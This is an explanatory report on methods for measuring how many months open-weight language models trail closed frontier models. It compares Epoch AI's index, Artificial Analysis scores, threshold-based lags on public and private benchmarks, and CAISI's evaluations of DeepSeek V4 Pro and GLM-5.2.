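# Benchmark Scores and User Experience as Evidence of How Far Open-Weight AI Models Trail Closed Ones

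## What it means for open models to be months behind

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers learned in training, called its parameters or weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some developers publish them, so anyone can download the model, modify it and run it on their own or rented machines. These are called open-weight models. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface (API). The closed frontier consists of the most capable released models that are available only through the developer's service.

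Open-weight models generally trail the best closed models. People usually express the gap as a lag, meaning the number of months between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Estimates made in 2026 range from about two months to about ten. Some of that spread is real disagreement about the models, but much of it comes from people using the same term for different measurements.

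"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Licences can also restrict what people may do with the weights. According to Lambert, companies that sell access to Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open need a separate agreement above $20 million, and the licence of GLM-5.3 requires a security review above $10 billion.

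### The models in December 2026

The leading closed models come from three American companies: Anthropic, with its Claude models, OpenAI, with the GPT-6 series, and Google, with Gemini 4. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first as of 3 December 2026, using a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

The strongest open-weight model on the same scale is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains an existing model further on tasks. The model is very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The other big Chinese developers are Z.ai (also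 known as Zhipu), which makes GLM-5.3; Alibaba, which makes Qwen; and DeepSeek.

In the United States, Meta pioneered open-weight models with Llama from 2023 and later turned to closed ones. It returned to open weights on 15 October 2026, when *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced an 816-billion-parameter model. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows that this was an existing Meta model whose weights were now public. Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December, and Raschka ranks it, rather than Meta's model, first among US open-weight models.

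The lag of an open-weight model should be measured to the day its weights are published, as Raschka does, because some of these models are closed when they first come out. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights until 28 August. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai did this because the model had become better at finding security holes than the company had planned.

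### One lag, from start to finish

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of the same type, 130 days (4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the team that runs the coding test WeirdML, uses o1-preview and R1 to explain its method. The team sets score thresholds on a test, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time from when a closed model first crosses each threshold to when an open-weight model first does. R1 passed several thresholds that o1-preview had been the first to pass, and each yields a lag of 4.3 months.

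Raschka, using a different set of scores, also finds that R1 was 130 days behind at launch. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lag is the time between two models' release dates, and the scores only determine which two models are compared. Any test that matches R1 with o1-preview will give a lag of 130 days.

Using a different test can change which open model counts as matching a given closed one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, averages several benchmarks from the reasoning period into one score. On that average, R1 fell 12.1 points short of the early reasoning frontier, and only DeepSeek's revised version of May 2025 made up the difference, for a catch-up time of 8.5 months. Both figures can be right, because R1 had matched o1-preview at some levels of some tests after 4.3 months, while open-weight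 models needed about twice as long to match the early reasoning frontier on the whole set.

### Points and months

The score gap is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on one date. People often report it as if it were the lag, but turning points into months takes one more number, the speed at which the closed frontier has been climbing:

lag in months ≈ score gap ÷ points the closed frontier gained per month

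The faster the frontier improves, the shorter the lag that a given score gap represents. If an open model trails by 8 points and the frontier has been gaining 2 points a month, the frontier was at the open model's score four months ago, so the lag is four months. With the same gap, the lag would be two months if the frontier had been gaining 4 points a month, and eight months if it had been gaining 1. The gap in points can therefore widen while the lag in months shrinks.

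Raschka's figures for December show that the number of days a benchmark point represents can vary widely. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 and Amazon Ergo 323. Closed models had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier and Ergo's 177 days earlier. The 31 points between Claude and Kimi correspond to 93 days, or about three days a point. The 14 points between Kimi and Ergo correspond to another 84 days, or six days a point.

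The two measures also change at different times. When a closed developer releases a better model, the score gap widens that day, but the lag stays the same because the date on which closed models first reached the open model's level hasn't changed. Between open-weight releases, the lag grows by a day every day, even if no scores change. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind 29 days later, with the same score, so two estimates of the lag can differ by a month just because they were made on different dates.

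### Looking back and looking forward

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the best closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight model. The forward-looking lag is how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed models. R1 matched o1-preview after 4.3 months. That is the forward-looking lag as of September 2024, when o1-preview appeared, and also the backward-looking lag as of January 2025, when R1 caught up.

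Today's backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ, because the first depends on how fast closed models have been improving and the second on how fast open-weight models will improve. If the gap is again 8 points and the closed frontier has gained 2 points a month, the backward-looking lag is four months. Open-weight models will need 5.3 months to reach today's frontier if they gain 1.5 points a month from here, or 3.2 months if they gain 2.5. Most people who ask about the lag want the forward-looking number, but only the backward-looking one is available when they ask.

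Averaging only the gaps that have already closed does not solve this problem. For example, a closed model might have crossed three thresholds a year ago. Open-weight models crossed the first after four months and the second after eight, and have yet to cross the third. The two finished gaps average six months, but the third has already lasted twelve, so the average for all three is at least eight. *How far behind are open models?* avoids this bias by dating every gap to the open-weight release that closed it and measuring how long the gap had lasted by then.

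The threshold method will tend to give longer lags than Raschka's, even on identical data. An open-weight model that scores far above earlier open models crosses several thresholds at once, including low ones that closed models passed long before, whereas Raschka looks only at the score each model finally reached. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 produced a data point of about ten months this way, although the team explained to a reader that the model was less than ten months behind.

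### One skill, and models nobody outside has seen

How far open-weight models trail closed ones varies widely by skill, which an average lag doesn't show. *Open-weight models*, a page of measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives an average lag of four months in May 2026, but six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. Mozilla found open-weight models level or ahead in front-end coding (building web pages and interfaces), and closed models clearly ahead in professional knowledge work. The lag can also differ within a single field. In Z.ai's own figures, which Cornelißen reproduces, GLM-5.3 scores 84.5 on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, slightly above Claude Fable 5 (83.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6), but it remains behind both at turning a vulnerability into a working attack. Someone worried about attacks would want to know the lag on that second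 skill, which can't be worked out from the overall average or the result on finding vulnerabilities.

All of these figures compare released models. Laboratories finish training a model well before they release it, and Raschka notes that they may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay between the end of training and release at 218 days for GPT-4. For Claude Fable 5, they get 114 days by assuming that training of the underlying model, Mythos, ended in mid-February 2026.

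The open developer's delay between training and release also affects the measured lag, but in the opposite direction from the closed developer's. Suppose an open-weight model comes out 120 days after the closed model it matches. If the closed developer held its model for 114 days after training and the open developer held its own for 14, the two training runs ended 120 + 114 − 14 = 220 days apart. The measured lag is then little more than half the time between the training runs.

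Cloutier and colleagues discuss these delays to answer the objection that recent catch-up times look short only because closed developers now spend longer on safety testing. They reply that GPT-4 waited even longer before release. This is a fair reply about the trend, though it rests on two models and a guessed date for one of them. It doesn't address how large the lag is. The lag between release dates measures how long a capability was available only through a paid service, and it understates the closed laboratories' lead whenever they hold their models back longer than their open rivals do.

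### What goes into a score

Nearly every lag starts from benchmark scores, and a handful of terms recur whenever people argue about them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The questions in a public benchmark, such as the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond, are on the internet. A private benchmark has unpublished questions, so that developers cannot easily train on them. Those questions are not fully private once someone tests a closed model, because the tester must send them to the developer's servers. For that reason, the question set of the puzzle test ARC-AGI is called "semi-private".

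Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers gather training text from the internet, where public benchmarks are posted. A contaminated model can recall an answer without being able to work it out, so its score overstates its ability. The measured lag is too short if contamination is worse among open-weight models, and too long if it is worse among closed ones.

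Benchmark-targeted training, in which a developer trains on tasks built to resemble the test but never on the test itself, is harder to detect. Cloutier and colleagues say that model makers can easily raise public scores by creating practice environments that closely mimic the benchmark tasks. Filtering test questions out of the training data does not prevent this, and outsiders can find it hard to distinguish from honest improvement. For example, 杨 (2026) reports in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* that Z.ai kept GLM-5.2's base model for GLM-5.3 and credited the whole gain to post-training, with dozens of times as many long-task environments. The score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. That increase may reflect general skill or practice on tasks much like the test, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

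The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, files, instructions and repeated turns. On long tasks, a tester measures the model and harness together. Moonshot AI reports 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Amazon's own run of Kimi K3.1 Pro gave 63.3%, and an independent leaderboard lists Opus 5.5 at 65.2%. Differences in harness, settings or hosting can change a result by that much, and here they widen the gap from 0.7 points to 1.9. Testing every model with the same harness removes one of these causes. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026) summarizes a report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. It cites a software-engineering test that used a common harness, in which GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both solved 69% of tasks.

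Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, can be set to low, medium or max effort (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). More effort usually takes more time and money, so a score means little without the setting. On Z.ai's in-house coding test, 杨 reports, GLM-5.3 on its "High" setting solved 31.4% of tasks using about 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task, while Claude Opus 4.8 on its top setting solved 29.5% using about 120,000. GLM-5.3's lead might well have been larger at equal token use, but Z.ai designed the test.

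Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It lets a developer copy some of a stronger model's ability without repeating the research behind it, and Cloutier and colleagues count it among the reasons no advance stays secret for long. But an outside developer can't start collecting a model's outputs until people outside its laboratory can use it.

### The headline figures

Blind votes, market data and users' accounts yield no number of months, so the table gives those results in words.

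| Kind of evidence | Date | Headline lag or result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score, Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025; May 2026 | about 3 months; 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Combined score, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Combined leaderboard in Hugging Face's report | November 2026 | 2–5 months | 凤凰网 |
| Average of agent benchmarks | August 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
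| Public benchmarks, by threshold | 2026 | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks, by threshold | 2026 | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task a model can complete | September 2026 | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Blind votes on front-end code | 2026 | Kimi K3 entered in first place | Mozilla |
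| Market share on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models | August 2026 | eight of the ten most-used models had open weights | Mozilla |
| Practitioner report | August 2026 | SemiAnalysis staff preferred Claude Fable 5 to the higher-scoring Kimi K3 | Cloutier and colleagues |

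## Estimates from combined benchmark scores

Most of the shortest lags in the table come from combined scores. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis each merge the results of many benchmarks into one number per model.

Testers combine benchmarks partly because single ones become saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years. Gaps on different tests are also hard to compare. In figures that Epoch AI updated in February 2025, OpenAI's o1 led Phi-4, then the best downloadable model, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. Whether the 29-point gap is the bigger lead depends on how hard each test is and how sharply its scores separate models.

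### From many tests to one number

The simplest way to combine benchmark scores is to average them. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index does this with a chosen set of difficult tests, including GPQA and Terminal-Bench. An average is easy to understand, but it is fair only if every model takes every test. It also weights every percentage point equally, so going from 50% to 54% counts as much as going from 95% to 99%, although the second improvement removes four-fifths of the remaining errors.

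Psychologists met the same problem with exams. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains, they developed item response theory (IRT) to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test. US government evaluators also use IRT to compare open-weight and closed models. Its simplest version gives each model one number, its ability, and each task one number, its difficulty:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

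A model's chance of solving a task is the logistic function of the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. One unit more ability raises it to 73%, two units to 88% and three to 95%. Because the curve flattens near the top, going from 95% to 99% takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 84%.

The formula also makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. Suppose model A scores 73% on test X and 50% on test Y. Its ability is then one unit above X's difficulty and equal to Y's, so Y is one unit harder than X. Model B never takes X but scores 73% on Y. B is therefore one unit above both Y and A and two units above X, and the formula predicts that it would score 88% on X. Real results never agree this neatly, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing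 the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists being able to compare models with no benchmark in common as one of the index's main advantages. The method does need enough models that took the same tests. If few models had taken both X and Y, a fluke in one model's results would shift the estimated difficulty gap between the tests, and with it every comparison between models that took only X and models that took only Y.

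*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistical method behind the ECI. The method treats a whole benchmark as a single item and adds a third number, the benchmark's slope:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A benchmark's slope describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. On the coding test WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model's expected score rises from 39% at ECI 140 to 59% at ECI 150. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it rises from 25% to 72% over the same range. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

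Only differences between the numbers matter in these formulas, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI score has meaning only in comparison with other models' scores. If one model is four points above ARC-AGI's difficulty and another is four points below, the formula predicts scores of about 70% and 30%. The same 8-point gap centered on WeirdML's difficulty gives about 58% and 42%. Epoch AI also notes that when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. At that rate, a model 8 points ahead could handle tasks about three times as long.

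### Epoch AI's estimates of the lag

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year, but its October 2025 analysis shows that the lag varied widely during 2024. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 in May 2024, after about 14 months. Two months later Meta's Llama 3.1 405B drew level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the lag was zero until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. Llama and Claude count as level because the difference between their scores, 128 and 130, was not statistically significant.

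The October analysis found that the lag averaged 3.5 months between January 2023 and October 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI gives the lag as 3 months in its headline. The mean score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

Epoch AI's next estimate, published on 29 May 2026, used a different method and put the gap at four months and 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11 points). For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available, found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and counted the days since. It resampled the benchmark results many times, refitted the whole index each time, and counted the closed model as significantly better only if the open-weight model beat it in fewer than 5% of the refits.

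This rule favours open-weight models, since one could lose in 94% of the refits and still count as level. Noise also shortens the estimated lag, because a model with few or erratic results gets a wide range of refitted scores and can more easily win in 5% of the refits. Epoch AI reports that the estimate would rise from four months to six if the open-weight model had to have the higher score. Six months is better as a single best guess, because the 5% rule counts the open-weight model as level in nearly every doubtful case.

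The closed frontier's rate of progress gives a rough check. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months, which is closer to six months than to four.

*The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the lag as widening slightly, but the October and May figures are weak evidence of this. Four months is well inside October's interval, and the earlier average covers nearly three years while the later one covers five months. October's 7-point gap and May's 8-point gap are also not in the same units. Epoch AI refits all the scores together as new results come in, so a model's score can change even if the model doesn't. In October, Epoch AI compared the 7-point gap to the distance between o3 and GPT-5, which then scored about 144 and 150. By May, o3 had risen to 147,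 less than 3 points below GPT-5, and Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had gone from 134.8 to 140.6. Some of this may come from a change in how Epoch AI handles reasoning effort, because the October table scores many settings separately and the May table gives each model one score.

As of late November 2026, Epoch AI had published no newer estimate of the general lag. Its later figures cover single skills: the six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

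These estimates are often confused with another figure from the same index, the lag of Chinese models behind American ones. Epoch AI found that this lag has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. That is twice the October lag for open-weight models, even though most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese. The figures differ partly because the best open-weight model was American for long stretches, as Llama 3.1 405B was in mid-2024.

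### How much one score can change the lag

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released with open weights on 20 April 2026, scores 151.60 in Epoch AI's May table. GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, scores slightly lower, at 150.21. The first closed model to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro (153.45), released on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind at release.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.44 to 159.28. The table below shows what the lag would have been at other scores within that interval, with every closed model's score held fixed.

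| Kimi K2.6's score | First closed model to score as high | Release date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148.5–150.0 | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| 150.1–150.2 | GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 6.4 months |
| 150.3–153.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| 153.5–154.1 | GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 4.3 months |
| 154.2–155.8 | Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 2.4 months |

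If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, about half the distance to the bottom of the interval, its lag would have been 8.4 months instead of 5.0. A score 2.6 points higher would have cut the lag to 2.4 months. A score at the top of the interval would have put the model ahead of every closed model released by that date.

The jumps come from the uneven progress of closed models. The top closed score hardly moved between August and early November 2025, and then Gemini 3 Pro raised it by more than three points in a day. An open-weight model that scores just below a plateau like this gets a lag several months longer than one that scores just above it. Elsewhere, an error in the score does not change the lag. Any score from 150.3 to 153.4 gives 5.0 months.

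The published interval probably exaggerates the danger, however. GPT-5's interval in the same table runs from 146.38 to 157.62, which is about as wide as Kimi K2.6's and just as lopsided. This suggests the two models share much of the uncertainty, so a refit that raises one model's score tends to raise the other's. Shared errors don't change which model is ahead. This is why Epoch AI compares models within each refit, and why an 8.4-month lag is less likely than Kimi K2.6's interval alone would imply. Averaging over many days and several open-weight models also smooths some of the jumps.

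### Lags from the Artificial Analysis index

The programmer yaroslavvb (2026) did a similar calculation in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For each open-weight model that outscored all earlier ones (23 of the 324 on the site), it finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. On 17 June 2026 the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, with a score of 51. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

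Claude Fable 5 scored 60 at the time, nine points above GLM-5.2. Because the 3.4-month lag is backward-looking, it would have been the same if Claude Fable 5 had scored 52 or 70.

These lags should be shorter than Epoch AI's, because yaroslavvb measures each one on the day the open-weight model is released. Epoch AI also counts the days after that, as the lag grows until the next release. The smallest lag in the June calculation was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro at its release in April 2026.

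The two indexes also rank the closed models differently, and this can matter more than the counting rule. On the Artificial Analysis index, the first closed model to match DeepSeek V4 Pro was Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026. On the ECI, Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored slightly higher than Sonnet 4.6 (153.5 against 152.6). An open-weight model released on the same day as DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the same scores as Sonnet 4.6, would have been 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 5.2 months behind on the ECI.

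Epoch AI's May table can also imply a shorter lag than the June calculation. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, has the longest lag in the June calculation, 9.8 months, because it only matches Claude 3 Opus, released that March. In the May table, DeepSeek V3 scores six points above Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed models above it are o1-preview and o1-mini, which were about three and a half months old when it was released.

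The ECI is probably the better guide for DeepSeek V3. The June calculation applies one current version of the Artificial Analysis index to models of all ages, and its tests are so hard that old models score near the bottom. yaroslavvb warns that rankings near the bottom are noisy, and left out a small open-weight model, Solar Mini, because the index ranked it above stronger models of its time. Cloutier and colleagues avoid some of this problem by comparing models era by era.

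As a result, the two indexes show different trends. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag fell from almost ten months at the end of 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. Epoch AI's averages rose slightly, from 3.5 to 4 months. Much of the fall depends on the doubtful result for DeepSeek V3, and the rise is within the margin of error, so neither trend is well established.

In *Prediction* (2026), the AI company Doubleword fitted a straight line to the falling lags from the Artificial Analysis index and extended it, half in jest, until the lag reached zero around 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on that day, by Raschka's figures. A straight line fitted to a falling lag will eventually reach zero, whether or not open-weight models are about to take the lead.

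Raschka's December scores come from Artificial Analysis's separate Progress Index and can't be compared with the June scores of 60 and 51. The lags are easier to compare, since both are in days or months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days (2.1 months) behind when its weights came out, compared with 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### The case for combined scores, and their blind spots

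Combined scores cover many benchmarks. The ECI draws on 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, so a developer gains little by training hard for one of them. Combined scores are also easy to check. Epoch AI publishes its method, code and a table of scores, so anyone can rework the Kimi K2.6 example or apply a stricter rule for catching up. yaroslavvb also published code. Google DeepMind, which makes closed models, funded the paper behind the ECI and its staff helped write it, but Epoch AI owns the index and outsiders can rerun the calculation.

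The main theoretical weakness is the use of a single scale. In the ECI formula, a model with more ability has a higher expected score on every benchmark, so the formula cannot represent two models that are each better at different things. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an extreme case that arose from adding people to the scale. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on the science questions of GPQA, while many models do the opposite. No single number can produce both orderings, so the paper gives each model and each group of people four abilities instead of one.

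Open-weight and closed models differ less from each other than models differ from people, but the lag between them still varies by skill. The ECI gives a figure within that range, which depends on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch AI has included. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cyber capabilities, which help with questions about those fields.

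Saturated tests can distort ability estimates even when the formula is good. With ARC-AGI's slope and difficulty, a model's expected score rises only from 96% to 99% between ECI 160 and ECI 170, so a few lucky answers could raise its estimated ability by several points. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

That requirement excludes models with too little useful data, but it also delays scores for new ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026 and still had no ECI score in the May analysis. The Artificial Analysis index ranked it above every earlier open-weight model, so Epoch AI may have overstated the lag for the last five weeks of the period it analysed. Leaving out a new model does not always have this effect. In October 2025 Epoch AI thought its estimate of the gap looked too large because it had not yet scored two new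 open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, which it expected to beat the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1. But gpt-oss-120b later scored 140.8, below R1's 142.2.

Epoch AI takes scores for some older benchmarks from developers' own reports, and acknowledges that developers may publish only results that make their models look good. It offsets this risk, for both open and closed models, with its own tests and with independent leaderboards, which include both good and bad results.

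Combining benchmark scores does not protect against benchmark-targeted training. Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. Adding more public benchmarks would not solve this. If a developer has prepared for one test, the model's other scores will mostly outweigh the inflated result. But if it has prepared for most of them, the scores will be consistently high, and the formula cannot distinguish that from real ability.

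## Results on private and held-out tests

Contamination and benchmark-targeted training raise scores only on tests that a developer can prepare for, so some testers keep their questions private. A test is "held out" if the model has had no chance to train on it, whether or not the questions are secret. Estimates from 2026 that rely at least partly on such tests put open-weight models six to ten months behind, while most estimates from public tests fall between two and six months.

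### One method, two groups of tests

The broadest comparison is *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Ihle (2026), who runs the coding test WeirdML, publicized it in late May. The post applies its threshold method to 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. This gives about 110 lags, each the time between a closed model and an open-weight model passing the same score. The estimated current lag is 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The threshold method tends to give long lags, but that cannot explain the difference, because the post uses the same method for both groups.

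In both groups, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. No benchmark belongs to both groups, so their agreement is some evidence that the growth is real. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, the lag has shrunk since the end of 2024.

Few benchmarks test every major model, and a missing model can distort the measured lag. If a tester skips the open-weight model that would have passed a threshold first, the lag is measured to a later one and comes out too long. The team had Claude Opus 4.7 judge, for each threshold, whether the recorded models were plausibly the first to pass it, and dropped the threshold if they were not. The team overruled some of these judgements, always to keep a threshold that would otherwise have been dropped.

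When the team did its analysis, the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 had no official score for the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the comments, the team agreed with a reader that a score of 40% would have added several lags of about five months and some of eight or nine months to the private group. US government testers had measured 46%, but the team was reluctant to use a result from a different test setup.

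Luck also affects which model passes a threshold first, because scores vary from run to run. If five closed and two open-weight models all have a true ability just below the threshold, the closed group gets five chances at a lucky pass and the open-weight group gets two. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, which makes the lag look longer than it is. The team acknowledges this bias but has not corrected for it.

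Data quality also varies. One independent tester ran every model on some benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, but developers or other outside parties submitted most of the scores for several public tests, such as MMLU and Terminal-Bench. On Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of expert knowledge, every open-weight crossing comes from five results the team added by hand from public or self-reported sources. If those scores are inflated, the measured lag on public tests is too short.

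Known leaks in private tests mostly favour closed models. OpenAI funded the mathematics test FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. ARC-AGI's semi-private questions pass through closed developers' services during testing. Either could make closed models cross score thresholds too early, which would overstate the lag on private tests. The true difference in lag between public and private tests may therefore be smaller than the headline figures.

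### WeirdML

Three private tests in the study have clean data, meaning that for each test, one tester ran every model in a comparable way. They are WeirdML, SimpleBench and the time-horizon tests of the research group METR. In WeirdML, a model must write code that trains a small machine-learning system on unfamiliar data. The system may have to recognise a shape from 512 points, some of which are noise, or predict the results of chess games between beginners.

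The testers run the model's code for up to two minutes on a fixed graphics card and send back the accuracy and any error messages. The model can submit code five times, and its best attempt counts. The final score averages several of these five-attempt runs on each of 17 tasks. Six tasks are public as examples, and only the names of the other 11 are known.

On most of the evidence so far, R1 was 4.3 months behind o1-preview. However, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis, found that neither R1 nor its May 2025 revision matched OpenAI's first reasoning models on WeirdML. The Chinese models Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 only roughly equalled the revised R1, and open-weight models had still not caught up eleven months after o1-preview came out. The analysis calls its conclusions tentative because they rest on very few models.

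### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had come out that month. CAISI (2026) reported that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to publish. On CAISI's own tests, it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

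CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, not open-weight models with closed ones. This makes little difference for recent models. When Ihle's team repeated its analysis with Chinese models as the only open-weight ones, the results since July 2024 were nearly the same.

CAISI's suite had nine tests covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI describes two of the tests as held out and uncontaminated: the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI built. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes.

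To combine the results, CAISI uses the simplest form of item response theory. It then puts the models' abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest closed model in the comparison, scored 1260. Each figure has a margin of 28 points. The difference is 460 points:

ratio of the odds = 10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds on the same task are about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance of success. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, V4 Pro solves it about 7% of the time.

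The eight-month lag is backward-looking, so GPT-5.5's score does not affect it. Opus 4.6, which scored 999, is the more useful comparison. V4 Pro would have needed about 200 more points to match it, or roughly three times its odds of success on each task. Those 200 points account for the difference between CAISI's estimate and the one based on DeepSeek's tests.

### GLM-5.2

In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI judged that the model, released on 16 June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at that point. It performed at a similar overall level to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so it was about six months behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb had put the same model 3.4 months behind.

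The table combines CAISI's May and July results, in per cent. "Contest mathematics" covers three tests, so the table gives the range of each model's scores.

| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | yes | 90 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | yes | 74 | 75 | 72 | 80 | 79 |
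| Contest mathematics | yes | 96–97 | 96–99 | 92–95 | 96–97 | 96–100 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | yes | 74 | 75 | 79 | 87 | 81 |
| PortBench | no | 44 | 42 | 60 | 61 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | semi-private | 46 | – | 63 | – | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | yes | 32 | 39 | 46 | 48 | 71 |

GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond but scored 42% on PortBench, where Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench the model scored well below even Opus 4.6.

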